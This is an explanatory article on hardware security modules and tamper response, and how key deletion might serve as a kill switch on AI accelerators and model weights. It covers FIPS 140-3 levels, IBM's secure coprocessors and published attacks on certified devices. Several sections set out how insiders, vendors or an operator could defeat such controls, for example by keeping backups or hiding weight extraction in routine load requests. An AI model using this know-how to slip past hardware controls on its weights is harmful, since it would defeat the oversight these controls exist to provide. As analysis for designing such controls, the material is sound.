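# Key Deletion on Tampering: Hardware Security Modules as a Model for Kill Switches on AI Chips, and the Insider Problem

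## Hardware security modules, tamper response and what a deleted key does

A hardware security module (HSM) is a sealed device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. A computer sends it a document to sign or a file to decrypt and gets back the signature or the readable file. Better-protected models also have sensors that detect someone drilling into the casing. The device then erases its keys, and everything encrypted under them becomes unreadable.

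Keeping the key inside the HSM matters because a thief can use a copied key anywhere, without the owner noticing, for as long as anyone relies on it. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to the HSM can misuse the key only until the owner shuts the intruder out.

Organisations buy HSMs where one stolen key would do great damage. Banks use them to check card PINs. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their signing keys in them, and *FIPS 140-3*, from the software vendor Keyfactor, recommends independently validated models for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a list of validated devices and software. In early December 2026 the list included the HSM behind Amazon's cloud key service, one from Microsoft, general-purpose models from Thales and Entrust, and the security devices inside postage meters from Pitney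 Bowes and Quadient. Postage meters are instructive because the customer who keeps the device also has the best reason to break into it.

The same kind of device could in principle control access to an AI model. A model consists of its weights, learned numbers that anyone who has them can run, and it runs on AI accelerators, which are specialized chips such as GPUs. If the accelerators could read the weights only with a key from a sealed device, erasing the key would stop them from loading the model. An HSM is good at keeping out a burglar, but in the AI case the party to be stopped may be the company that owns the building, administers the machines and trained the model.

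### Evidence, resistance and response

Tamper-evident design makes a physical intrusion visible afterwards. A familiar example is the "warranty void if removed" sticker over a screw. In *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, Andrew "bunnie" Huang rates such stickers as very basic protection and offers buyers of Precursor, his pocket-sized secure computer, a seal that is harder to forge. The owner draws a word or picture on tissue paper and sets it in clear epoxy over the sensitive parts of the circuit board. Anyone who reaches those parts has to damage the drawing, and the owner can recognise their own drawing without any equipment.

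The epoxy is also an example of tamper resistance, which is design that makes an intrusion slow, expensive or likely to damage the device. It does not come off once it has set, so Huang will not repair or replace a unit after its owner has tried to seal it. Resistance does not make the secret safe, however. Huang estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars of equipment has a good chance of recovering a key from almost any permanent storage. Once the laboratory has studied a given model, each further unit takes a few days and tens of thousands of dollars. These are one experienced designer's rough figures, but they suggest that a hard casing offers little protection against a state or a large company.

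Tamper response is an automatic action, usually key deletion, that a device takes when its sensors detect an intrusion. The device typically keeps the key in memory that needs a battery to hold its contents, and its sensors are wired to wipe that memory. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann, Perez and colleagues, 2001) describes a device that wipes its secrets on signs of penetration, extreme temperature, abnormal voltage or radiation. It does this in hardware because software would be too slow.

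Designers combine seals, hard casing and sensors because each fails alone. A broken seal helps only if somebody inspects it and can still act on what they find, and a seal does not deter a thief who keeps the device. An attacker with enough time can get through hard casing. Sensors that trigger a wipe need the casing to slow the attacker's tool, so that the wipe finishes before the tool reaches the memory.

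How much tamper protection a use needs depends on the attacker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for sealed AI accelerators, distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect not to be caught, from overt ones, who do not mind being seen. Tamper evidence is enough to deter covert adversaries, so it can support a check on what an AI developer has already done. A promise about future use needs tamper response, because a developer who has decided to break the promise openly can ignore a broken seal.

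A tamper sensor that fires by mistake destroys the key, just as it would during a real break-in. Huang considers battery-backed keys a poor place for valuable long-term secrets because one false trigger could wipe out millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Owners usually keep a backup of the key, which is sensible for users such as banks. A backup is awkward for a kill switch because it could be used to restore the deleted key.

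### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The main security standard for these devices is the US government's FIPS 140-3, which also covers cryptographic software. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the product, and NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the result. The technical requirements, set at four increasingly strict levels, come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which the US government adopted by notice in the Federal Register (2019).

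| Level | Casing | Key deletion | Abnormal voltage and temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Some way to erase unencrypted keys, which the operator may carry out by hand | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque, with seals, coatings or locks that show an intrusion | The module itself erases unencrypted keys and reports when it has finished | No requirement |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating that an intruder can hardly remove without serious damage | As at Level 2, and automatically when someone opens a cover or door | Either sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys, or laboratory tests showing that extremes do not compromise it |
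| 4 | For a device of several chips, an envelope of sensors around everything inside | Immediate and uninterruptible, covering encrypted keys as well | Sensors that shut the module down or erase its keys; tests alone no longer suffice |

The last column is there because a chip running outside its rated voltage or temperature can make errors, and some errors expose secrets. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, the 2019 standard also added tests at the higher levels against non-invasive attacks, which work from outside the case, for instance by measuring how much power the chip draws.

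For a kill switch, the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most, because only Level 4 requires a multi-chip device to detect penetration through its walls. Level 3 requires automatic deletion only for covers and doors, so a solid block of hardened resin with no door can pass without any sensor that would react to a drill. Buyers tend to understand Level 3 more broadly, and Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline* sums it up as adding "tamper detection and response".

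A certificate can also have little to do with hardware. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, updated 2026) lists certificate 5581 for a software library for the Go programming language, at Level 1, with physical security marked as not applicable. At least one leading AI chip has a certificate too. *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, from the certification firm Corsec, announced that Nvidia's H100 GPU was certified at Level 2 in July 2026. Level 2 requires tampering to leave evidence, but it does not require the chip to erase anything when someone opens it.

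Many HSMs in service were certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, and those certificates were due to lapse in September 2026. NIST (2019) scheduled their move to its Historical List for 22 September, while Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, and most vendors gave the date as the 21st. The move appears to have gone ahead. NIST's active list does not show which standard each certificate was issued under, but of the 400 certificates numbered 4401 to 4800, most of them from 2023 and 2024, fewer than fifty were still listed in early December, about what one would expect if the FIPS 140-2 certificates had been removed. The full list then had 771 entries.

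Replacements have been slow. In July, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 614 completed FIPS 140-3 validations, with 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. On 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* still listed 181 modules, including IBM's current HSM, the 4770, and models from Thales, Entrust and Utimaco.

Federal agencies should not include a module with historical status in new purchases, but FedRAMP lets a cloud provider keep using one if the provider records it as a risk. The device and its sensors still work as they did in August.

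### A key that gates a model's weights

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fill about 1 TB. The operator encrypts the weights under a 32-byte data key, and a sealed device, device A, encrypts the data key under a device key that never leaves the device. The disk then holds the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, both of which are useless without device A. Loading the model requires device A to decrypt the data key, which then decrypts the weights.

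Now device A detects an intrusion and erases its device key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. The terabyte of data on the disk is unchanged, but nobody can read it. The data key has 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

The design relies on deleting a key because that takes far less work than overwriting the data. Overwriting 1 TB at 5 GB per second takes more than three minutes, and the drive needs power throughout, which an attacker can cut. Dyer and colleagues met the same problem on a much smaller scale in the IBM 4758. They reasoned that no tamper-responding device can guarantee enough power to erase its flash memory, so they encrypted the data there and kept the key in battery-backed memory that the device could wipe at once.

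Deleting device A's key makes one copy of the weights unreadable by one route. Other routes stay open:

- Any plaintext copy of the weights is untouched. That includes a backup from before the encryption and the working copy in an accelerator's memory, since the chip has to compute on readable numbers.
- If device B holds the same data key, encrypted under B's own device key, then B can still open the file.
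- Someone who wrote down the data key, or kept a backup of A's device key, can carry on as before.

A company serving a popular model needs many devices that can decrypt the model file, plus spares in case one fails. Anyone with one working device can use the model, so shutting it down means disabling all of them. Tamper response is therefore a good defence when a single machine is stolen, because the thief gets 1 TB of unreadable data and the owner restores service from another device. It fails as a way to retire a model against its operator's wishes, because the operator can restore the model from a single backup.

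Somebody therefore has to know where every key and every plaintext copy is. The sensors cannot detect this, and usually only the operator knows it.

### Three things called a kill switch

People use "kill switch" for any mechanism that stops a chip or a model from being used, and the proposed mechanisms do quite different things.

Deleting a key makes the copy of the model encrypted with it permanently unreadable, unless someone kept a backup of the key. The accelerator is unharmed and can still load another model, or the same model from a plaintext file. The secure device may also keep running. An IBM 4758 that has wiped its secrets might still execute the same application, but it can no longer prove that it is a genuine, intact unit.

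Permanently disabling a chip stops it from running anything, whoever supplied the weights. Petrie and Aarne want a sealed accelerator to respond to tampering this way, before an attacker can bypass the device's built-in rules or extract its keys. The weights themselves are unaffected, so a copy stored elsewhere can still run on other chips. A false alarm means losing an accelerator as well as a key, so Petrie and Aarne include rare false positives among their design goals.

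Withholding a licence stops a chip when its current permission runs out. Petrie and Aarne describe a simple version in which the firmware, the low-level code inside the chip, requires occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator for the chip to keep running. No sensor has to fire and nobody has to reach the machine. The effect is reversible, since a new licence starts the chip again. However, withholding a licence does not keep the weights secret, and the operator can run whatever the current licence allows until it expires. The method also depends on the security of the firmware that checks the licence.

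The choice depends on the threat. Key deletion suits the theft of a model, since the thief may have plenty of chips and lack only the weights. If an operator already holds the weights, only measures that act on the chips can work, and only if the operator cannot find enough chips that lack those measures.

### Insiders

An insider here means anyone with legitimate access to the device, its keys, its firmware or its manufacture, including whole organisations. Tamper sensors measure physical conditions such as a broken circuit, a voltage or a temperature. An instruction from an authorised party changes none of these, so an insider can often get what an outsider would have to drill into the device to reach.

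The operator runs the model and has physical or administrative control of the hardware. It has unlimited time with the machines and good reasons to open them, such as repairs. If it also trained the model, it had the weights in plaintext before any sealed device was involved. Deleting the key can then stop the operator from using the model only if encryption began during training, or if somebody can confirm that no earlier copy survives.

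A device's other security checks depend on its root of trust, a component with a built-in key. The chip vendor designs this component and could keep a record of the keys or leave a hidden way in. Petrie and Aarne say their design has to exclude both secret back doors and deliberate security flaws, and they want outside parties to be able to check the system. Sealing makes that harder because the casing keeps out inspectors as well as attackers. Huang therefore ships the epoxy in the box and leaves the sealing to buyers, who could not examine a factory-sealed board for implants.

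Evaluators are supposed to make up for this, but the testing laboratory's client is the vendor, and the laboratory has to learn enough about the device that its knowledge is worth stealing. Its certificate also covers less than many buyers assume. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned but well-informed blog post, lists what lies outside the tested boundary: the application that calls the module, the policy for managing keys, the people who hold the operator cards, and the ceremony that put the first keys inside. The post also repeats a sales engineer's remark that over 90 percent of customers who buy certified HSMs turn the certified mode off. The figure is hearsay, but certification does not prevent an operator from turning that mode off.

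The firmware signer holds the key that makes a device accept new code. On many chips this is the vendor again. Whoever controls the signature can change what the device does with its secrets, and the sensors register the update as ordinary operation. In the IBM 4758, according to Dyer and colleagues, the party that owns a software layer has complete control over what later loads into it. Petrie and Aarne would instead have the device accept an update only when enough pre-specified stakeholders have approved it. This rule, called a quorum, helps as long as the stakeholders are independent of each other.

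Key custodians are people who hold backup keys, or the cards and passwords that authorise the device to use its keys. They may work for the operator or for an outside body. A custodian who keeps an extra copy of a key can undo its deletion, and one who loses or refuses to use their share of a backup key can make a deletion permanent when it was not meant to be.

Finally, a state can compel any of these parties. It can order a vendor to sign an update, a custodian to hand over a share or an operator to open a rack, and it can forbid them to tell anyone. The device cannot distinguish a signature given under a court order from one given freely, so it will accept both. Spreading a quorum over several companies offers little protection if one government can compel them all.

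## The IBM secure coprocessor: tamper response in layers

The IBM 4758, which went on sale in August 1997, is a server card built to keep secrets from anyone who physically possesses it. IBM called it a secure coprocessor because customers could run their own programs inside the sealed module that held the keys.

In *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, Smith and Weingart (1998) use electronic cash to explain what a secure coprocessor is for. Each user has a card that stores a private key and a balance, and two cards exchange messages to move money between them. Every user would gain by raising their own balance, so the card has to protect the balance from the card's owner.

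The 4758 received the first Level 4 certificate issued under FIPS 140-1, the forerunner of FIPS 140-3, in November 1998. IBM has since replaced it several times, and the latest generation it sells is the 4770. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) certified the 4770 at Level 4 of FIPS 140-2.

### Casing, sensors and memory

IBM's engineers Smith and Weingart had little confidence in seals. They feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, change it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. They also doubted that anyone would inspect the card, because the user might be the attacker and the manufacturer might not want the liability of declaring it free of tampering. They therefore used the casing to slow an intruder down until the sensors reacted.

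IBM wraps the circuit board, "as if it were being gift-wrapped", in flexible sheets that carry several layers of conductor grid. A monitoring circuit checks each layer for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, and detects accidental contact between layers. An intruder who gets through one sheet must then get through the next, while the pierced sheets may still be active. Data enters and leaves through a thin flexible cable that comes out between the folds, so the wrapping needs no hole for a connector.

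IBM then embeds the package in potting, a compound that hardens around it. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the potting, so it is hard to find them and nearly impossible to get through the potting without damaging them. A grounded shield encloses the whole package and reduces the electromagnetic signals that leak out.

IBM also sold a cheaper Level 3 version of the card, the Model 23, with almost the same protective circuitry. According to IBM (2000), its main trigger for erasure is a contact on the cover instead of the conductive mesh used in the Level 4 version. IBM claimed only that "many" physical penetrations would trigger erasure.

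Other sensors react to conditions in which the electronics might misbehave. In the current 4770 they have two stages. A mild excursion makes the card pause until conditions return to normal, and a severe one makes it erase its secrets permanently. IBM (2023) gives these thresholds:

| Condition | Card pauses and keeps its secrets | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
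| Heat | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | Below 4.76 V on the 5 V supply | Battery below 2.4 V |
| High voltage | Above 5.89 V on the 5 V supply | Above 6.28 V on the 5 V supply, or above 4.2 V on the 3.3 V supply or battery |

The first 4758 kept its most important secrets in 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed static RAM. The same battery ran the sensors when the server was off, so they protected the card in a warehouse as well as in a server.

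When a sensor fires, a circuit erases the memory by connecting its power line to ground. It also isolates the data, address and control lines so that no current can reach the memory through them, then holds the rest of the card in reset. The processor takes no part in this, so the erasure works even if the processor is off or running hostile software.

The circuit does not erase the flash memory, although flash keeps its contents without power. An intruder who reads it finds only the card's programs, which do not have to be secret, and customer data encrypted with a key that the circuit has erased.

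Later cards go further. The security policy for the 4765 (IBM, 2012) describes a special chip that holds the most valuable keys and erases itself in less than a millisecond. Other memory chips lose their contents more slowly, but by then the keys needed to decrypt those contents are gone. IBM also uses key deletion for routine data erasure. The card's start-up firmware can replace the key that encrypts an application's stored data, which makes the old data unreadable without the application's involvement.

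Smith and Weingart reported that their own team had not broken the card. They also wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and that physical security would remain a race between attackers and defenders. In 2001, outside researchers published a successful attack that went through the card's command interface without touching the wrapping.

### Traces in erased memory

A memory chip can keep its data after its power is cut, a problem known as memory remanence. Smith and Weingart describe three causes. At low temperatures, static RAM can keep its data even with its power line shorted to ground. Ionizing radiation can have the same effect. A memory cell that has held the same value for a long time can also retain an imprint of it.

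To counter cold, the temperature sensor triggers the wipe while the chip is still warm enough for the wipe to work, which is why the 4770 treats −38 °C as an attack. By the 4765, IBM had put temperature sensors inside the protected chip as well as around it, so that an attacker could not evade detection by cooling only part of the module. The 4758 also erased its secrets when it detected significant radiation.

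The 4758 relied on its software to guard against imprinting. The 4765 uses a memory chip that periodically inverts every stored bit so that no cell holds the same value for long. IBM put this function in hardware so that untrustworthy software on the card could not interfere with it.

These accounts all come from IBM, and Smith and Weingart give no measurements of how much data survives at a given temperature. Customers have to trust IBM's engineers and the testing laboratory to have set the threshold with enough margin.

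### Start-up and the one-way ratchet

Physical protection does little if the card's own software leaks the keys. Smith and Weingart assumed that any rewritable software might behave "arbitrarily badly", through malice or error.

In their example, specialists find a hole in the card's operating system a few months after release. IBM sends out a patch, and each card signs a receipt to confirm the installation. The receipt proves nothing if the faulty operating system could read the signing key, because an attacker might have copied the key before the patch arrived. The operating system must therefore never have access to that key.

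The 4758 has four layers of software. Miniboot 0 and Miniboot 1 are IBM's start-up firmware, and the upper two layers are an operating system and an application. A reset forces the processor to start running Miniboot 0 from a fixed address in permanent memory. Miniboot 0 tests the hardware it needs, verifies itself and Miniboot 1, and then hands control to Miniboot 1. Miniboot 1 tests the remaining hardware, checks the upper two layers and starts the operating system, which then starts the application.

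The start-up checks are only meant to catch random memory faults. The coprocessor guards against malicious software when someone loads a new program. Miniboot normally accepts a program only if it is signed by the party that owns that layer, and hardware locks stop all other software from writing to the program memory.

The same kind of lock protects the secrets, but simple hardware cannot easily distinguish trusted code from untrusted code. Smith and Weingart considered having trusted code present a password, but doubted they could hide it from hostile software. They also considered monitoring the address of each instruction, but that would have required complicated circuits because an untrusted program can call the same instructions as a trusted one.

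The designers chose a rule based on time. The most trusted code runs first after a reset and cannot run again until the next reset. A separate microcontroller holds a number, called the ratchet, which starts at zero. Software can raise the number but cannot lower it. Only a reset returns it to zero, and a reset also sends the processor back to Miniboot 0.

| Ratchet | What is running | Protected pages of secrets it can read or change | Stored programs it can rewrite |
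|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Miniboot 0 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | All rewritable layers |
| 1 | Miniboot 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | All rewritable layers |
| 2 | Operating system, starting up | 2 and 3 | None |
| 3 | Application, starting up | 3 | None |
| 4 | Application | None | None |

The key that signs the receipt is on page 1. If a hostile application takes over the operating system completely, it still can't read that page, because the ratchet is by then at 2 or higher and the read instruction never reaches the memory chip. The attacker can lower the ratchet only by resetting the card, which puts Miniboot back in control.

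The scheme limits the damage from bad software, but as *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* explains, a running card cannot recover from corruption until someone resets it. IBM used a simpler arrangement in the later 4765, which has one processor for the security firmware and another for the operating system and applications. The second processor cannot write to the program memory or reach the firmware's secrets. With that separation in place, IBM dropped the fine-grained ratchet.

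### Proving that a card is genuine

A remote party also needs to know whether it is dealing with a real card or an ordinary computer imitating one. In the last stage of manufacture, each card generates a key pair from its own source of random numbers. The private key stays in battery-backed memory, and IBM's factory signs a certificate for the public key. A valid signature from the card is then evidence that nobody has opened it, because opening it would have erased the private key.

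IBM does this in the factory because, without secrets in the card, there is no reliable way to show that nobody altered it on the way to the customer. The drawback is that the card must then stay within its temperature limits throughout shipping and storage.

The factory certificate covers the card and the firmware it shipped with. To cover later software, IBM added outbound authentication, now more commonly called attestation, in which a device signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs. When Miniboot 1 updates itself, the old version generates a key pair for the new one, signs the new public key and deletes its own private key. When the application changes, Miniboot 1 creates a new key pair for the operating system layer and certifies that the pair belongs to that exact configuration. The first 4758 could authenticate only its firmware, and the Model 2 extended this to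 operating systems and applications in 2000.

Someone who follows these certificates back to IBM's factory can conclude that a message came from a particular program on an intact card, unless that program disclosed its key. The owner of a model could use this to send a decryption key only to a card running an agreed program. The certificates do not show that the program is well written or that its author is honest, but they preserve its history, so overwriting a malicious version does not remove it from the record.

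### IBM as an insider

IBM designed the card, made it and signed its firmware, so it was the most powerful insider. According to IBM's *Security Policy* (1998), the company keeps no database of device secrets, never needs to see a customer's application and has no "backdoor access" to the customer's secrets on the card.

Emergency repairs made it hard for IBM to avoid keeping a database of card secrets. If Miniboot 1 is damaged, the card loses its public-key software, and IBM then needs a secret shared with that particular card. Smith and Weingart had the card generate the secret, encrypt it for IBM and store the encrypted copy. When the card comes back for repair, IBM decrypts that copy, so it doesn't need a database. An emergency repair also destroys the secrets of everyone else who has software on the card.

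Firmware updates were the more serious problem, because each layer has complete control over the layers above it. A malicious Miniboot update could therefore read everything on the card. IBM let the owner of an upper layer decide in advance how the card should treat updates to the layers below. The owner can trust them always, never, or only when the owner has countersigned them. If IBM sends an update that the owner does not trust, the card can still install it, but destroys the owner's secrets as part of the same operation. The code already on the card does this, so the new version cannot skip it.

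Several developers asked the 4758 team why it offered options when clearly only one setting was necessary. Each had a different setting in mind.

Under a strict setting, a hostile update deletes the keys. IBM, or a government that compelled IBM, could destroy the customer's secrets this way but could not read them. This is probably the most useful idea in the 4758 for anyone designing a kill switch, because it limits the vendor without requiring the customer to trust future versions of the firmware, although the customer must still trust the version already on the card.

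The customer therefore still has to trust the factory. Smith and Weingart suggest that a suspicious customer open and examine a number of cards, using design criteria and code listings that IBM would provide under a special contract. This would reveal a change made to every card but would probably miss one made to only a few. If one card in a thousand were bad, a customer who destroyed 50 cards to examine them would have about a 5 percent chance of finding a bad one. The customer can also have a card replace its original key after delivery, so that the new key comes from software the customer could have examined in other cards.

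Customers must also trust whoever controls the certification key, because that party can certify a fake card as genuine. They can reduce this risk by adding their own certificates and having their applications accept only cards that carry both certificates. This works for a bank that buys and registers its own cards, but it is harder for an outside party that has never possessed them.

Finally, the customer trusts the firmware signers. IBM remains the base authority for firmware on the 4770. The 4758 team describes how IBM needed diagnostic information from some cards already in use, so it built a debugging version of the operating system layer and addressed it to one card, whose owners had asked for it. The same command would have failed on any other card. A signer could target a single card in the same way without its owners' consent. The safety of the application's secrets would then depend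 on the trust settings the application's owner had chosen.

IBM also built a remote kill command into the 4765. It makes the card destroy all its secrets, and no command works afterwards. Each instance of the command applies to particular cards and needs IBM's signature. IBM intended it for customers who want to destroy a card they cannot physically reach.

The command would be much less useful against an unwilling operator. The card accepts such commands only during start-up, and only through the computer it is plugged into. An operator who controls that computer can withhold the command, and the card will keep working.

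### What the protection costs

The wrapping that keeps tools out also traps heat, and the 4758 team found that this limited how fast the components inside could run. According to IBM, the later 4767 draws at most about 23 watts, whereas a single AI accelerator can draw hundreds.

The battery has to work for as long as the card holds secrets. IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC EJ27 and FC EJ28; CCIN 4765)* warns installers that the batteries power the card even when it is outside a server, and that losing that power, or a short circuit that lowers the voltage, disables the card permanently. A bank therefore has to replace batteries on time and with care, but this dependence on the battery is useful for a kill switch, because a stolen card that nobody maintains will eventually erase itself.

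False alarms are the most awkward drawback. Smith and Weingart mention that cold storage or a mishandled battery removal can erase an undamaged card. When the 4770 gets too cold, it pauses about 38 degrees before the point at which it erases its secrets, but when it gets too hot, the margin is only about seven degrees.

IBM wanted to be able to rescue such cards, but Smith and Weingart explain that it could not do so safely, because an erased card has no secrets left to prove that it is intact and a well-funded attacker can copy everything else about it. They called the problem "basically unsolvable" but still designed a revival procedure, which relied on identification data that survived the erasure and marked the revived card's new certificate with a warning. IBM's support team decided not to offer the procedure.

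The 4765 dropped revival, so the card no longer had to keep any secret after an alarm. IBM instead added a diagnostic program that runs only on a card that has erased itself, so engineers can investigate what set off the alarm. With earlier cards, they had to take the module apart, which destroyed the evidence.

Customers can lose a card without losing their keys. The 4770 leaves most of these keys on the host computer, encrypted with a wrapping key that the card holds. Administrators can export the wrapping key in encrypted shares using Shamir's secret sharing, in which a set number of shares reconstruct the key and any smaller number reveal nothing about it. If the card erases itself, the customer can enter the shares into a replacement and keep using the keys.

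## Certified devices whose secrets came out without a tamper alarm

In 2001, researchers used commands from IBM's own published set to extract keys that should have stayed inside the IBM 4758. They left its casing alone, so the sensors had no physical change to detect.

Tamper response also fails when an intruder reaches a spot that has no sensor, as researchers showed on payment terminals in 2008. Flaws in the device's own software can also expose secrets without triggering the tamper response, and in 2019 another team used several of them to extract all the secrets from an HSM. All of these devices had passed an official evaluation.

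### Permitted commands on the IBM 4758

Banks that bought a 4758 got IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) with it for free. This software has commands for handling a bank's keys, including those that protect PINs. It is older than the card and also runs on other IBM computers. In November 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge published *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a set of web pages explaining how one bank employee could use the CCA to extract keys.

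The employee needed permission to enter part of a key and about 20 minutes with the card. Bond and Clayton estimated that three or four people in a bank had the necessary access, and thought an accomplice could steal a password from one of them. The only special equipment was a $995 circuit board, which then ran for about two days.

This was enough to obtain every exportable key in the card. One of these could be the key a bank uses to calculate the PINs for tens of thousands of customer accounts. The theft would leave no evidence, so the bank would probably learn of it when customers complained about withdrawals they had not made.

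The attack did not affect the card's certificate. According to the University of Cambridge pages, the hardware and start-up firmware had passed at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, but nobody had validated the CCA. Bond and Clayton said they were still impressed by the casing and the firmware, but they objected to the marketing because only a very knowledgeable buyer would realise that the certificate did not cover the commands the bank would use.

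IBM had known about this type of attack for almost a year. In a public statement quoted on the University of Cambridge pages, IBM said that the method assumed a trusted insider who could run programs of their choosing and copy information out. It said that standard industry practice would prevent this, and called the method "infeasible in realistic system implementations". IBM also advised customers to disable the command the attack relied on. APACS, the trade body for UK banks, said that banks no longer used the 4758. This puzzled the researchers, because most people regarded the device as the state of the art.

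Bond and Clayton had considered how banks work. An earlier, theoretical version of the attack needed three sessions at the card, with a week to a month between them, and a bank might well have noticed. Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how they reduced this to a single ten-minute session. They tested it in a simulated bank, so the test did not settle IBM's claim about real banks. Arnold (2002), writing from IBM to a security mailing list, said that nobody had reported such an attack on a card.

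Clayton and Bond also explain why a thief might prefer the HSM to the bank's mainframe. Changing an account balance on the mainframe creates a mismatch that routine checks will find, and the bank keeps its logs in several secure places. But banks audited the commands sent to their HSMs poorly, and stealing a key leaves every balance correct. The theft of model weights would likewise be hard to notice, because the operator's own copy would still work.

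### Splitting duties between insiders

Banks already split the entry of each important key among several officers. Each officer enters one part, the card combines the parts, and one part alone reveals nothing about the finished key. The CCA was flawed because it gave a single officer too much influence over that key.

IBM fixed this in February 2002 with release 2.41 of the CCA, which separates the duties in software so that the officer who checks and completes a key can no longer modify it. Clayton and Bond confirmed that the release blocks each technique they had used. The release also has settings that turn the new protections off, for customers who upgrade for other reasons, so the bank has to control who can change those settings.

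Separating duties is a good defence against one dishonest employee, but IBM never designed it to stop all the officers acting together. As Clayton and Bond point out, officers who all collude can learn the key without a flaw in the software. University of Cambridge slides on the attack describe the arrangement as two officers "trusted" not to collude, with the quotation marks in the original.

The split protects a key better when the officers decide independently. Suppose one officer in a hundred would help to steal a key. If two officers decide independently, the chance that both would help is one in ten thousand. If both follow orders from the same director, the chance is as high as the chance that the director is dishonest, perhaps one in a hundred, and adding a third officer under that director would not lower it.

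IBM's reply therefore holds only when the insider is an employee of an honest bank. A company that wanted to get around a restriction on its own model would itself be the insider, and it could appoint all the officers, change the settings and decide who enters the room. To prevent this, at least one officer would have to answer to someone outside the company.

Even that might not be enough, because an operator of AI accelerators may not need a flaw or a conspiracy. In the simple design with one sealed device and a separate accelerator, the permitted command to load the model leaves readable weights outside the sealed device. If an outside body insisted on approving each load, 1,000 machines that each restart once a week would send it more than 140 requests a day, nearly all of them routine, and it would soon have to automate its approval. The operator could then get the weights out by sending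 requests that look routine.

### Payment terminals with a gap in their sensors

A payment terminal belongs to a shop or the shop's bank, but it has to protect the shop's customers. Staff have free access to it, and criminals have posed as service engineers to gain access to terminals. For *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used models in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

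Visa had approved both models. Under its rules, manufacturers could qualify in any of four ways, such as showing that defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal, or that inserting a bug that steals PINs would take more than ten hours. Neither terminal met any of the four. With some practice, the researchers needed only minutes and materials that cost almost nothing. The recording equipment cost a couple of hundred pounds, according to their public summary, *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*.

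They repeated the attack on a working terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent, for the BBC programme *Newsnight*. They obtained the card details and PIN of a journalist who had agreed to take part, and the terminal's tamper detection did not react.

The Ingenico terminal had a switch to detect when someone opened the case, a dense mesh to detect drilling, and a potted processor module with its own mesh. Drimer and colleagues judged that both terminals protected their stored cryptographic keys fairly well. But the customer's PIN and card details passed unencrypted between the card and the terminal, over a connection that the sensors did not properly cover. Anyone who recorded them could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and use it at cash machines abroad.

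Encrypting the PIN would have made the gap much less serious, but UK banks had chosen cheaper cards that could not do this, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. Drimer and colleagues therefore blamed the system as a whole more than the casing. Someone who had worked on a closely related product told them that the requirements for each component met or exceeded best practice, but designers had no guidance on how their component fitted into the overall security.

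The core specifications for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa, but no single document explained what each part had to protect. Drimer and colleagues proposed a short document, made public if the public relies on the system, that lists each protected boundary, the secrets that cross it and the attackers it should withstand. Designers of AI accelerators could write a similar document. Weights move from a disk through a host computer to the memory of many chips, so even a perfect seal around one chip would not protect a readable copy on the cable next to it.

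### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The manufacturer of a terminal chooses and pays the laboratory that evaluates it. Drimer and colleagues argue that the manufacturer will naturally pick the laboratory that charges least and gives its product "the easiest ride". Laboratories competing for this work therefore have a reason to lower their standards. Visa or a national agency approves the laboratories, which ought to limit this, but these bodies appear never to have withdrawn an approval. Drimer and colleagues suggest that the approving bodies fear undermining confidence in the scheme and are reluctant to drive the work abroad.

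The buyers of the certificate may not mind if a certified device leaks its secrets. Drimer and colleagues observe that such evaluations are most common where one party runs a system and others bear the losses when it fails. The operator can then use the certificate to show that it took proper care. When customers reported fraud, UK banks routinely accused them of negligence or even complicity, and banking experts cited a terminal's certification in court.

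Drimer and colleagues sent their findings to the manufacturers and the approving bodies in November 2007. Visa never acknowledged them, although the researchers could see that it had downloaded the paper. Ingenico did not answer their questions, and Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred the researchers to the other organisations.

APACS replied that the earlier evaluations had found no specific vulnerabilities that needed further measures. It said tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, criminals had simpler methods, and the terminals would stay in service. It refused to name the laboratories and said it knew of no credible evaluation scheme that published its reports.

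GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, contradicted that last point. It was responsible in the UK for Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, and it said that reports on certified products have to be public. The Ingenico terminal was not certified. APACS had approved it on the basis of a secret report and called it "Common Criteria Evaluated", and GCHQ did not oversee that work. GCHQ said it would object only if someone falsely described a product as "certified".

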